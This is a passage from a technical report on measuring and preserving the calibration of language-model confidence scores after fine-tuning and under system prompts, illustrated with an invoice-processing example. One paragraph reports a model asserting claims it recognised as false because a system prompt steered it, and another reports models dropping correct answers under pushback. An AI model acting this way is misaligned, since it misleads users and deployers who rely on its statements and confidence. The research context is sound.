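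The prompts listed categories such as "Miscellaneous" and "Internal Project" without defining them, which probably made the models look worse than they would in a well-prepared deployment. DistilBERT, a much smaller language model that Gupta trained on 33,486 labelled tickets, got 87.9% right with an ECE of 0.043.

Under Gupta's costs, a wrong category is five times as expensive as having a person sort the ticket. Automatic sorting is therefore worthwhile only when the chance of an error is at most one in five, so confidence must be at least 80%. Gupta corrected the scores with 500 labelled tickets for each model and prompt, and ECE fell to between 0.014 and 0.049. With seven of the eight combinations of model and prompt, the corrected scores left every ticket to a person. With the eighth, only 19 of 1,000 tickets were sorted automatically. The corrected scores were well calibrated, and they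 correctly showed that these models were not good enough for the job.

In software, a model's calibration depends on what counts as a correct answer. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) points out that most earlier work measured confidence on general tasks or on whether code works, not on whether it is secure. Suppose a model writes 100 functions with 0.9 confidence in each, and 90 pass their tests but only 60 are free of security flaws. The model is perfectly calibrated for a developer who wants working code, but overconfident by 30 percentage points for one who needs secure code.

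### Outside tests of a model sold as calibrated

The company TypeSafe released Jev in September 2026 and describes its probabilities as calibrated. Instead of writing text, Jev returns a choice from fixed options, a position on a scale or the probability that a statement is true. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) tested it on 37 datasets without further training and found the probabilities for its choices well calibrated. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) repeated seven published political science studies and found Jev better calibrated than GPT-6 Luna's token probabilities on all eight tasks it compared. But the open model Qwen3.8-27B was about as well calibrated as Jev when human coders supplied the right answers.

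The claim also held up fairly well on Demir's legal questions with missing answers, where Jev's ECE was 0.056. The drawback was that Jev also chose "none" for 26% of the questions that did have a correct holding. Good calibration doesn't make Jev accurate in every field. Du, Zhao and colleagues found that it chose correctly in 75% to 77% of clinical judgments based on text, but in only 36% to 39% of assessments based on measurements such as blood pressure. The invoice company could ask Jev for the probability that a total extracted by another model is correct, but would have to test that use on its own invoices.

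## Checking calibration after fine-tuning

If a general model misreads too many totals, the invoice company can fine-tune it on invoices its clerks have already entered. Fine-tuning will probably raise accuracy, but it will also change the confidence scores.

### How training changes confidence

In supervised fine-tuning, each training example pairs a question with one reference answer. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the reference answer. The loss is 0.36 at p = 0.7, 0.11 at 0.9 and 0.01 at 0.99. A model that gives the reference answer a probability of 0.9 would already choose it, so raising p to 0.99 lowers the loss and makes the model more confident on that example, but no more accurate.

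This doesn't have to cause overconfidence. Suppose many invoices have a smudged digit that is a 0 in 70% of cases and a 6 in the rest, and the model can't tell the cases apart. The average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the model gives 0 a probability of exactly 0.7. At a probability of 0.99, the loss is 1.39. Overconfidence can develop when training repeats the same invoices several times and the model learns to recognise them individually. It can then give each reference digit a probability of 0.99, which cuts the loss to 0.01. The model can't recognise new invoices in this way, but its high confidence may remain.

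Fine-tuning also teaches the model a format. The model learns to put nearly all its probability on the way of writing a total used in the training data, rather than dividing it among several. This raises token confidence even if the model reads totals no better than before. If confidence was too low before fine-tuning, the increase improves calibration.

Calibration after fine-tuning also depends on what the model already knew. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) sorted school-level science questions by whether Llama 3 8B could already answer them. They fine-tuned the model on six mixes of equal size, ranging from only new questions to only known ones. Calibration generally worsened as the share of known questions rose, both on the same kind of question and on two other question sets. Accuracy and confidence rose together when the model was trained only on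 new questions, but when it was trained only on known ones, accuracy levelled off after about 200 training steps while confidence kept rising.

This is a problem for the invoice company. A good general model already reads most invoices correctly, so most of the company's training examples would be known ones. Leaving them out does not reliably fix the problem. When Wang, Shi and colleagues removed a quarter of the known examples, calibration improved on one question set and got worse on another.

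Reinforcement learning uses rewards instead of reference answers. Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and is shown the smudged digit again, which is a "0" in 70% of cases and a "6" in 30%. If the model answers "0" in 70% of its attempts and "6" in 30%, its average reward is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If it always answers "0", the average is 0.7. Training therefore pushes the model's probability of answering "0" towards 100%, although that answer is still right only 70% of the time. Repeated samples then all agree, so the consistency score and the token confidence both become too high.

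Training on human preferences can have a similar effect. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute it to preference collapse, in which the model favours the preferred answer more strongly than people do. If 70% of people prefer one of two answers, the model may give that answer nearly all the probability. Xiao and colleagues argue that this carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct.

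### What the developer's training leaves behind

Developers' post-training often harms calibration, as OpenAI found with GPT-4, but the damage is sometimes easy to repair. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested models they had trained on human preferences to be helpful and harmless. The models looked badly calibrated on three sets of questions. Adjusting the temperature, a number that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme, largely fixed this. The same value, 2.5, worked for all three sets, which suggests that training had made the probabilities too extreme in much the same way on each. Kadavath and colleagues called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that changing the temperature could not undo.

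Xiao and colleagues compared temperature scaling with further fine-tuning. They fine-tuned four open, preference-trained models to give the correct answer letters for 3,000 multiple-choice questions, then tested them on 2,000 other questions from the same sources and on a separate set of science questions. Each table cell gives the ECE for the same-source questions first, then the ECE for the science questions.

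| Model | After preference training | With one temperature | After further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.195 / 0.121 | 0.113 / 0.068 | 0.024 / 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 / 0.085 | 0.060 / 0.022 | 0.038 / 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 / 0.133 | 0.067 / 0.116 | 0.054 / 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 / 0.132 | 0.080 / 0.099 | 0.065 / 0.042 |

On the familiar sources, fine-tuning cut ECE from 14–20% to 2–7%, and accuracy rose slightly for all four models. The researchers also designed a penalty for miscalibration, but it made little difference here, so these results come from ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers. The temperature helped everywhere, but for OLMo most of the benefit disappeared on the separate set.

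Xiao and colleagues chose these four models because they were poorly calibrated, so the first column doesn't show how common the problem is. They left out Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B partly because it was already fairly well calibrated. A heavier form of fine-tuning, which also trained the models on the text of the questions, repaired Llama Tulu's calibration less well. It raised the model's accuracy on the familiar sources from 62% to 83%, but ECE there was 0.090, compared with 0.024 after the lighter version, even though the heavier version used the penalty.

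Reasoning models go through another stage of training, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and measured its stated confidence on eight sets of math problems and eight sets of other questions, mostly factual.

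| Training | Accuracy, math | ECE, math | Accuracy, other | ECE, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 45.4% | 0.469 |
| Reward for right answers | 64.2% | 0.315 | 43.9% | 0.515 |
| Reward that also scores confidence | 65.3% | 0.145 | 44.0% | 0.312 |
| The same, after fine-tuning on varied confidence | 67.2% | 0.086 | 45.7% | 0.182 |

When the model was rewarded only for right answers, its calibration improved slightly on math and worsened on other questions. The size of the calibration error suggests that nearly all of it is overconfidence. If so, the model's mean confidence rose by about two points on math and three points on the other questions. Calibration still improved on math because accuracy rose by five points. On the other questions, accuracy fell.

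The slight improvement on math may not be typical. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained the same model on a similar collection of problems and found that calibration error on a mathematics competition rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The two papers used different tests and error measures, which may explain the disagreement. Neither found that rewarding right answers was enough to make a model well calibrated. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) states as a general rule that calibration does not emerge from a reward for correctness, so developers have to train for it.

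One way is to subtract the squared error of the stated confidence from the reward, as in the third row of the table:

reward = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. The penalty is the Brier score for a single answer, so a model minimises its average penalty by stating its true chance of being right.

Wang, Luo and colleagues tested five rewards that take confidence into account. All five lowered ECE on math, but one left it slightly higher on the other questions than before any training (0.480). The researchers attribute the difficulty to how the model behaved before training, when fewer than 5% of its answers came with a confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning adjusts only what the model tries, so it can hardly teach the model to use low values it almost never states. Fine-tuning the model first on examples with low as well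 as high confidence helped, as the last row shows, but ECE was still twice as high on the other questions as on math. A developer's statement that it trained a model to be calibrated is therefore of limited use to a deployer who doesn't know which questions the developer trained it on.

### Fine-tuning for a particular use

Wang, Shi and colleagues also measured calibration after ordinary fine-tuning on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Llama 3 8B reached accuracies of 78% to 90%, with ECEs from 0.095 to 0.205. If all of the calibration error was overconfidence, the model's mean confidence was at least 96% on every set, even the one where it got 22% of the questions wrong. With confidence that high, almost every invoice would skip the clerk's review.

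Calibration was worse on questions further from the training data. After fine-tuning on the science questions, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.112 on that set and 0.234 on psychology questions. A temperature fitted on the science questions reduced ECE on the psychology questions only to 0.213.

The researchers designed their own method, CogCalib, to prevent the problem during training. It uses the loss on each example to estimate whether the model has already learned the answer, and discourages further confidence only on examples where it has. One version reduced ECE to 0.025 on the science questions, and another reduced it to 0.095 on psychology. These comparisons are between ways of fine-tuning and don't include the model's calibration beforehand, so they don't show how much of the error fine-tuning caused.

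Fine-tuning can also affect calibration on questions unrelated to the new task. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B facts about 200 invented authors. The model's accuracy on the new facts rose from 53.5% to 83.5%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the Brier score of its stated confidence rose by 14.7 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and its accuracy fell by 13.9 points.

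Much of the rise in the Brier score may reflect the extra wrong answers. If a model always states 90% confidence, each answer that changes from right to wrong raises its squared error from 0.01 to 0.81. If 13.9% of answers change this way, the score rises by 11.1 points, even though the stated confidence hasn't changed. This is equally bad for a user, since the model is wrong more often and no less sure.

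Prashant and colleagues propose FINCH, which takes smaller training steps when the loss is high, because high-loss steps are the most likely to damage what the model already knows. With FINCH, the model learned the new facts almost as well (83.3%) and lost only 2.6 points of accuracy on TruthfulQA, but its Brier score still rose by 9.1 points. By the same calculation, the lost accuracy would explain only about two of those points, so the confidence scores must have become less reliable. LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, did no better than standard fine-tuning (14.9 points).

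Differences between the tests may explain why these results seem to conflict with the finding that new material is good for calibration. The results seem to conflict because every fact about an invented author is new. But Wang, Shi and colleagues measured the probabilities of answer letters on subjects similar to the fine-tuning material, while Prashant and colleagues measured stated confidence on an unrelated subject. The invoice company could see both effects if it used the same fine-tuned model to read totals and to answer suppliers' questions.

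### A comparison of 216 combinations

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) is the broadest test of whether confidence scores remain usable after supervised fine-tuning. It covers 216 combinations of six open models with up to 14 billion parameters, three tasks (translation from English to Afrikaans, questions about a passage, and school mathematics) and twelve scores. The scores are based on token probabilities, agreement between repeated outputs, or both.

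The paper uses the word calibration for what this report calls discrimination. Its measure is the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which tests how well a score ranks outputs by quality. An analyst rejects the outputs one by one, starting with the least confident, and tracks the average quality of those that remain. Plotting that average against the share rejected gives a curve, and PRR compares the area under it with the areas for random and perfect rejection:

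PRR = (area for the score − area for random) / (area for perfect − area for random)

Suppose a model gives four answers with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and only the first and third are right. Accuracy is 0.50 on all four answers. If the least confident answers are rejected first, accuracy is 0.67 after one rejection, 0.50 after two and 1 after three, so the average is 0.67. Perfect rejection would remove both wrong answers first and average 0.79, while random rejection averages 0.50. Using these averages as the areas, PRR is (0.67 − 0.50) / (0.79 − 0.50), or about 0.57. PRR suits translations because their quality is a matter of degree, but like AUROC it ignores the scale of the scores and so doesn't measure calibration.

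After fine-tuning, PRR fell in 112 of the 216 combinations (43 significantly) and rose in 104 (47 significantly). The paper concludes that users can't predict from the original model whether a score will get better or worse, so they have to test scores after fine-tuning.

The advice is sound, but the even split is weak evidence for it. Some of the twelve scores rise with the model's confidence and others rise with its uncertainty, which is why, according to an appendix, paired scores have mirrored results. When BART, one of the smaller models, was fine-tuned to translate, PRR rose by 0.209 for average token probability and fell by 0.208 for token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability. Both changes reflect much the same improvement, but the second counts as a decline. For BART, Flan-T5 and Llama 3.1, eight of the nine pairings of model and task split exactly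 five scores against seven. Because the scores run in opposite directions, the total would split almost evenly whatever fine-tuning did.

The pattern is clearer for average token probability alone. Its PRR rose in 11 of 12 cases on translation and reading questions, but fell for four of the six models on mathematics. Even this pattern is uncertain, because the paper's tables are inconsistent. For BART on mathematics, the main table shows PRR falling by 0.467, while an appendix shows it rising from 0 to 0.024. The original models also often didn't attempt the task properly, so the paper also reports a comparison that starts from models already trained on the data once. In that comparison, PRR fell in 110 combinations, but only two of the declines were significant.

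Other results are more useful to someone fine-tuning a model. One more pass through the training data could lower PRR by as much as 0.29, and whatever scored best early in training did not always score best at the end. The number of training examples made a significant difference in 31 combinations, but in only 13 when the number of training steps was the same.

The paper also tracked individual outputs between the first pass and the end of training. For Llama 3.1 on the reading questions, token confidence rose while quality fell in 51% of cases, and confidence fell while quality rose in 12%. Confidence partly reflected how closely a question resembled the training data, which is a weak indicator of whether the answer is right. The paper reports the opposite tendency, towards underconfidence, for an agreement-based score. But that score measures disagreement, so unless the analysis reversed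 it, the apparent underconfidence would mean that outputs became both better and more consistent.

### Does fine-tuning always cause overconfidence?

Fine-tuning often makes models overconfident, but not always. Xiao and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning to make four overconfident models much better calibrated. Gupta's fine-tuned ticket sorter was well calibrated, and MedGemma was badly underconfident on the Finnish patient records.

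The model's state before fine-tuning explains part of the difference. If a model is overconfident and has much to learn, its accuracy can rise faster than its confidence, which improves its calibration. Calibration has more room to worsen in a model that is already well calibrated and knows most of the training material. The effect also depends on how long the training lasts and how much the training data differ from the questions asked in deployment. None of the studies offers a formula that combines these factors, so anyone who fine-tunes a model has to measure its calibration afterwards.

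### A before-and-after check

Before training starts, the invoice company should set aside some labelled invoices from suppliers whose invoices are not in the training data, because a model will do better on a supplier's layout it has learned than on a new one. If the company also uses the model for other work, it needs a second test set for that work.

It then runs the original model on these invoices and records each answer, its confidence and whether it is right. During fine-tuning, it saves several versions of the model and compares their accuracy and calibration on a separate validation set. If accuracy has levelled off and confidence is still rising, an earlier version is probably the better choice. Finally, it runs the chosen version on the invoices it set aside, with the same prompt, confidence score and grading rule as before. If the fine-tuned model needs a different prompt, the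 company should also test the original model with that prompt, to separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of fine-tuning.

Suppose the results for 1,000 invoices look like this, and the company accepts every total with a confidence of at least 0.9.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 600 answers at 0.9, 552 right | 900 answers at 0.95, 792 right |
| Low confidence | 400 answers at 0.6, 248 right | 100 answers at 0.6, 68 right |
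| Accuracy | 80% | 86% |
| Mean confidence minus accuracy | −0.02 | +0.055 |
| ECE | 0.020 | 0.071 |
| Brier score | 0.139 | 0.122 |
| AUROC | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Wrong totals accepted unchecked | 48 | 108 |

The fine-tuned model makes 60 fewer mistakes and has a better Brier score. But more than twice as many wrong totals reach the books, because the model now gives high confidence to 900 answers instead of 600, and is right on 88% of them instead of 92%. A fine-tuner who checked only accuracy and the Brier score would have approved the new model.

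Changing the 0.95 scores to 0.88 would make that group calibrated, but every answer would then fall below the threshold and all 1,000 invoices would go to the clerk. The underlying problem is that the score no longer separates right totals from wrong ones as well as it did, which is why the AUROC is lower. The company could go back to an earlier version from the same training run, try a different confidence score, or keep the original model and accept its lower accuracy.

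## Checking the effect of system prompts and conversation

A deployer can alter a model's calibration by changing the text that comes before the answer, even if the weights stay the same. That text includes the system prompt, any earlier conversation, the wording of the request and the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. Researchers have tested these effects mostly with prompts of a sentence or a short paragraph. A company's system prompt can run to several pages and combine many instructions, so the experiments are more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting how large the effect will be.

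### The chat format

A chat template is the fixed format in which a chat model receives a conversation, with marks showing who wrote each part. Models usually learn this format during post-training, so comparing a pre-trained model with its chat version mixes the effect of the training with that of the format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separates the two by running six open models on MMLU questions in three ways. The pre-trained version gets plain text, and the post-trained version gets the same plain text in one run and the chat template in another. The difference between the two plain-text runs is the effect of training, and the difference between the two post-trained runs is the effect of the format, apart from a slight change in the wording of the instruction.

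| ECE of token confidence | Pre-trained, plain text | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average of all six models | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

On average, training added 0.131 to ECE and the format added only 0.027. But the format raised ECE about as much as training did for Llama 3.1 8B, and made almost no difference for Qwen3 4B.

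Another effect of the format matters more to a deployer who asks a model to rate an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave models a question and placed an answer either in the model's own reply or in the user's message. They then measured the model's confidence in three ways: as the probability of the word "true" when the model judges whether the answer is correct, as a percentage, and as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". On MMLU, average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher, depending on the method, when the answer appeared in the model's own reply. The "up to 26%" in the paper's abstract appears to be the largest of these averages. For individual models, the difference ranged from 1.5 to 46 points. For GPT-5.2, the only commercial model tested, it was 8 to 22 points.

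Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking for confidence. Compared with the usual arrangement, this lowered ECE by an average of 0.10 to 0.26 on MMLU, and by 0.06 to 0.18 on school mathematics (GSM8K), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and a version of MMLU without answer options.

The MMLU result probably overstates the benefit for a deployer. The researchers presented all four options in turn as the model's reply, so three out of four of these replies were wrong and the ideal average confidence was 25%. The models' confidence in the four options added up to between 198% and 315%, so almost anything that lowered it would have improved calibration. A deployer scores only the answer the model chose. Suppose the invoice company's model is right 85% of the time with a mean confidence of 90%. If moving the answer to the user's message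 cuts confidence by 18 points, the model goes from 5 points overconfident to 13 points underconfident. The wording of the request also changed from "your answer" to "the answer", so position may not explain the whole difference.

If the company uses a second request to check each total, it should at least put the total in the same place every time, because a threshold set with the total in the model's reply doesn't apply when the total is in the user's message.

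### Roles and personalities

Many system prompts begin by giving the model a role, such as expert accountant. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested short role prompts on GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024. The models answered science questions as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. All three were more confident as an expert and less confident as a layman, but their accuracy stayed about the same. A company that tells its model to be an expert may raise the model's confidence scores without getting better answers.

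Demographic roles had a similar effect on Llama 3 and Claude 3 Sonnet, which stated less confidence than their accuracy warranted in every role defined by gender, race or age. GPT-4o changed little between roles. The paper's details on race are unreliable, because its introduction describes the Asian role as more confident than the others and its conclusion lists that role among the underconfident ones.

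Xu and colleagues showed each model ten questions and asked how many it could answer correctly, rather than asking for its confidence in each answer. The model then answered the questions in a separate prompt. When the models were given no role, this method made them less overconfident on hard questions. Averaged over nine combinations of subject and level, GPT-4o's ECE was 13.2%, compared with 23.2% when it gave an answer and a confidence together. (These averages are calculated from the paper's individual results, because its column of averages seems to have swapped GPT-4o and Claude in both rows.) The invoice company couldn't use this method to find which of ten totals to check, and the effect of roles may be different for confidence in single answers.

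*Judging with Personality and Confidence* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) did ask about single answers, and its role descriptions are closer to a short system prompt. A language model wrote the ten descriptions, each a paragraph about a person with a high or low level of one of five personality traits. Five models then rated a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3 and stated their confidence from 0 to 100.

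The role also changed the answers here. A prompt for low agreeableness (skepticism and blunt criticism) brought every model's ratings closer to those of human judges. On one collection of queries, it raised DeepSeek-v3's agreement with the judges from 0.275 to 0.308 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A prompt for high neuroticism raised Llama 3 8B's agreement from 0.064 to 0.139 on another collection.

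The main finding on confidence concerns low conscientiousness, a prompt that describes someone relaxed and disorganised. It beat the default prompt in all 24 combinations of model, instructions and collection on a measure called the harmonic mean of rewards (HMR):

HMR = 2 × R₁ × R₂ / (R₁ + R₂)

Here R₁ is 1 minus the mean confidence in wrong answers, and R₂ is the mean confidence in right answers. A higher HMR doesn't always mean better calibration, though Chen and colleagues treat it that way. If a model gives every answer the same confidence c, HMR is 2c(1 − c), which is highest at c = 0.5 regardless of accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 0.9 is perfectly calibrated but has an HMR of 0.18. If it always states 0.5 instead, its HMR rises to 0.5 and its ECE rises from 0 to 0.4.

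The result is good evidence that the prompt lowered confidence. Lower confidence may well have improved calibration too, because the models agreed so little with the human judges, but HMR can't confirm that it did. The opposite prompt, for high conscientiousness, asks for attention to detail and reliability, as a business's system prompt might. It kept confidence high on right answers for GPT-4o and both Llama models, but was worse at keeping it low on wrong ones.

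### Rewording the request

A deployer may also reword a prompt without meaning to change anything. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's confidence in a given answer changes when the instructions are reworded. They used nine models, 4,000 factual questions and five kinds of confidence score. They calculated the standard deviation of each answer's confidence across the wordings, then averaged these standard deviations over all the answers.

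Verbalized confidence varied most. On a question about a children's television series, GPT-4o's stated confidence in one answer ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 over seven wordings, while the answer's token confidence ranged only from 0.80 to 1.00 over ten wordings. Stated confidence was generally more stable in the larger models than in the smaller ones.

The comparison between verbalized and token confidence is not quite fair, because the researchers reworded different parts of the prompt. For verbalized confidence, they changed the request for confidence, including the scale (0 to 1, 0 to 10, percentages or phrases). For token confidence, they changed only the instruction to answer, with variants such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". Switching from numbers to phrases is a bigger change, and few deployers would make it by accident.

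*Look It Up* (2025), a study of models with web search, tested a smaller change and found a smaller effect. It compared a request to "rate your confidence" from 0 to 1 with a request to add a confidence score on the same scale. On 100 questions, the confidence scores from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet under the two wordings correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. These correlations are better evidence that the ranking of answers holds than that calibration does. If one wording raised every score by 0.1, the correlation would still be 1, but many more invoices could pass a threshold of 0.9.

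Stability alone also doesn't make a confidence score useful. A constant score is perfectly stable, and Xia and colleagues found that some of the most stable scores hardly differed between answers with different meanings. Mistral's stated confidence in a wrong answer about a television dance contest stayed between 0.80 and 1.00 under all seven wordings.

*From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) compared five styles of prompt for judging whether one thing directly causes another. None was consistently best calibrated across models and datasets, so a deployer can't simply look up the best wording. Prompting one small Gemma model to reason step by step lowered the ECE of its stated confidence on three datasets but did not consistently improve AUROC, so a test of a new prompt should include both measures.

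### Conversation and pushback

Most published calibration figures come from single questions, but a supplier who disputes a total may exchange several messages with the company's model. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured ECE separately at each turn of a conversation. They asked three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters factual questions, then urged them to reconsider with a persuasive message drawn at random from a prepared set. The table shows ECE on TriviaQA before and after the first such message.

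| Model | Token confidence, before | Token confidence, after | Stated confidence, before | Stated confidence, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 26.4% | 22.0% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.1% | 33.4% | 43.6% | 58.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.2% | 15.5% | 26.4% | 30.9% |

Calibration usually worsened on the other two question sets as well, though much less for Gemma than for the other models. The experiments with Llama show why, since the model changed far more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and its confidence did not fall to match. In 23.7% of the conversations where its confidence rose, Llama had changed a right answer to a wrong one.

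Much of the loss of calibration seems to come from the conversation before the answer, rather than from the new answer itself. When Zhang and colleagues recalculated token confidence for later answers with only the original question before them, ECE on second answers fell from 26.4% to 8.1% for Llama, from 33.4% to 24.7% for Qwen, and from 15.5% to 10.3% for Gemma. A deployer who can score a given answer this way could drop the conversation before computing the confidence. This doesn't undo a change from a right answer to a wrong one, but it makes the score less misleading. The result also fits Kim and Kang's finding that token confidence depends heavily on the text before the answer.

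The researchers scripted the pushback and sent it whether or not the first answer was right. Real users probably object more often when the model has made a mistake, so more of the model's changed answers would be corrections. Calibration in later turns may therefore differ from the experiment's, and may be better. The company can find out only from its own conversations, and it should keep separate figures for first answers and disputed answers.

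### Instructions on tone

Deployers often ask for short or confident replies. Asking for brevity can raise token confidence, as it did when Kim and Kang instructed the model to give a short guess. We can't tell how large this effect is from Xia and colleagues' prompts, because all ten of their instructions to answer include a request for brevity.

Chen and colleagues' personality prompts include some instructions on tone, such as to "convey confidence and emotional stability" for low neuroticism and to use concise, measured language for low extraversion. Neither prompt had a consistent effect on confidence across models and collections. But the models output only a rating and a number, so an instruction on tone had hardly any text to change. A customer service reply, where the user judges confidence from the wording, would be a harder test.

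*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) added approval, criticism or irrelevant remarks to prompts. All three raised stated confidence on average, approval most of all, and weakened its correlation with the models' token probabilities. An instruction to make stated confidence reflect those probabilities had no significant effect. By contrast, Hsiao's warning about past overconfidence did help newer models, so a deployer can't assume that a sensible instruction about confidence will work.

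A system prompt can also lead a model to state something it has identified as false. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, did worse than other recent Claude models on MASK, the test of honesty under pressure. Anthropic attributes the decline to system prompts that steer the model towards false claims, for example that the moon landing was faked. The model identified the claim as false in its reasoning but went along with it, partly because it judged the request to be low-harm.

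MASK measures honesty, not calibration, and its system prompts come from a benchmark. The result still matters for verbalized confidence, because the model also writes that on request. If a company's system prompt tells the model never to express doubt to customers, the model may treat inflating its confidence as another harmless request. Anthropic tested the model with the real system prompt of its chat service, claude.ai, and found that the prompt's safety instructions improved how the model handled harmful requests. This shows that a deployed system prompt can change behaviour, but it doesn't show how the prompt affects confidence.

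### A paired test

The invoice company can measure the effect of its own system prompt by running the same labelled invoices with and without it. The run without it still needs a minimal instruction to extract the total and state a confidence. If the company is checking a developer's figure and knows the developer's prompt, it should use that prompt instead. Both runs use the same model version, settings, type of confidence score and grading rule, and each invoice starts a new conversation.

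Suppose the results for 400 invoices are as follows, and the company accepts totals with a confidence of at least 0.9.

| | Minimal prompt | Company's system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Right totals | 328 (82%) | 332 (83%) |
| Mean confidence | 84% | 91% |
| Mean confidence minus accuracy | +2 points | +8 points |
| Totals accepted | 200 | 300 |
| Right among those accepted | 190 (95%) | 270 (90%) |
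| Wrong totals accepted | 10 | 30 |

The system prompt raised confidence by 7 points and accuracy by only 1. It tripled the number of wrong totals in the books, but a company that looked only at accuracy would conclude that the prompt was harmless or slightly helpful.

Using the same invoices for both prompts makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that, out of 400 invoices, the model got 16 right only with the system prompt and 12 right only with the minimal one. The 95% interval for the change in accuracy is then about −1.6 to +3.6 percentage points. With a separate sample of 400 invoices for each prompt, the interval would be twice as wide, because one sample might contain harder invoices.

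The company should also look separately at the invoices for which both prompts gave the same total. Accuracy on these can't have changed, so any change in confidence comes from the prompt's effect on the score. If mean confidence on 360 such invoices rose from 86% to 93%, the prompt is inflating confidence in identical answers. Running the minimal prompt twice shows how much scores vary by chance.

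To find the cause, the company can remove one part of the system prompt at a time, starting with any role or instruction on tone, and run the invoices again. If removing "You are an expert accountant" brings confidence back to 84% and leaves accuracy at 83%, the line was making calibration worse without improving accuracy. Some instructions, such as a rule about which of two totals to extract, have to stay, so the company needs to measure its threshold with them in place.

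To check the effect of conversation, an evaluator can ask the model the same questions once on their own and once after a typical exchange. To test how the model responds to pushback, the evaluator should raise the same objection after right and wrong first answers and report the two groups separately, because a model that gives up half its wrong answers when challenged isn't useful if it also gives up half its right ones.

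## Who can measure calibration for a specific use

The invoice company can run the paired test only if it can edit its system prompt, get a confidence score for every total and look up the right answer in its clerks' entries. Many organisations can do only some of this. Measuring calibration for a specific use requires the deployed configuration (the model version, settings and full prompt), inputs like those the system receives in use, a confidence score for each answer, the correct answers or later outcomes, and enough expertise to judge whether an answer is right. The table shows who usually has each of these.

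| What the measurement needs | Developer | Fine-tuner or vendor | Deployer | Outside evaluator | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed configuration | The model, rarely the deployer's prompt | Its own fine-tuned weights or prompt | Its own prompt, rarely the vendor's | What the others share | No |
| Representative inputs | Only from its own products | Some customers' | Yes | What the deployer shares | Their own |
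| Token probabilities | Yes | Yes with open models, otherwise if the provider supplies them | Often no | If the provider supplies them | No |
| Stated confidence or repeated samples | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the product hides them | Yes, with access to the system | Sometimes |
| Correct answers or outcomes | Rarely | Some, from customers' corrections | Sometimes, often late | What the deployer shares | For their own cases |
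| Expertise to grade | General | Some, in its sector | Often, among its staff | Can hire it | Varies |

Only the company has its invoices and knows which totals turned out to be wrong, but it often lacks the token probabilities, which the developer has along with the weights. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, write that organisations that adopt AI rarely have the developer information they need to evaluate it in their own setting. This is less of an obstacle for calibration than for a safety evaluation, because comparing scores with outcomes doesn't require the weights or the training data.

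*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), a paper on lawsuits involving AI, also lists documentation, expertise and infrastructure among the things that developers and deployers have and outsiders lack. It adds that disputes have centred on access to models and data, although these alone don't determine how a system behaves. For the invoice company, behaviour also depends on the prompt and the settings.

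Even a deployer that wrote its own prompt may not know the model's full configuration. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) points out that firms often reach a model through a hosting provider rather than its developer, and the host can change how it runs the model. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues queried 189 model services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models, which customers might expect to be the most stable. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

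### Which models return token probabilities

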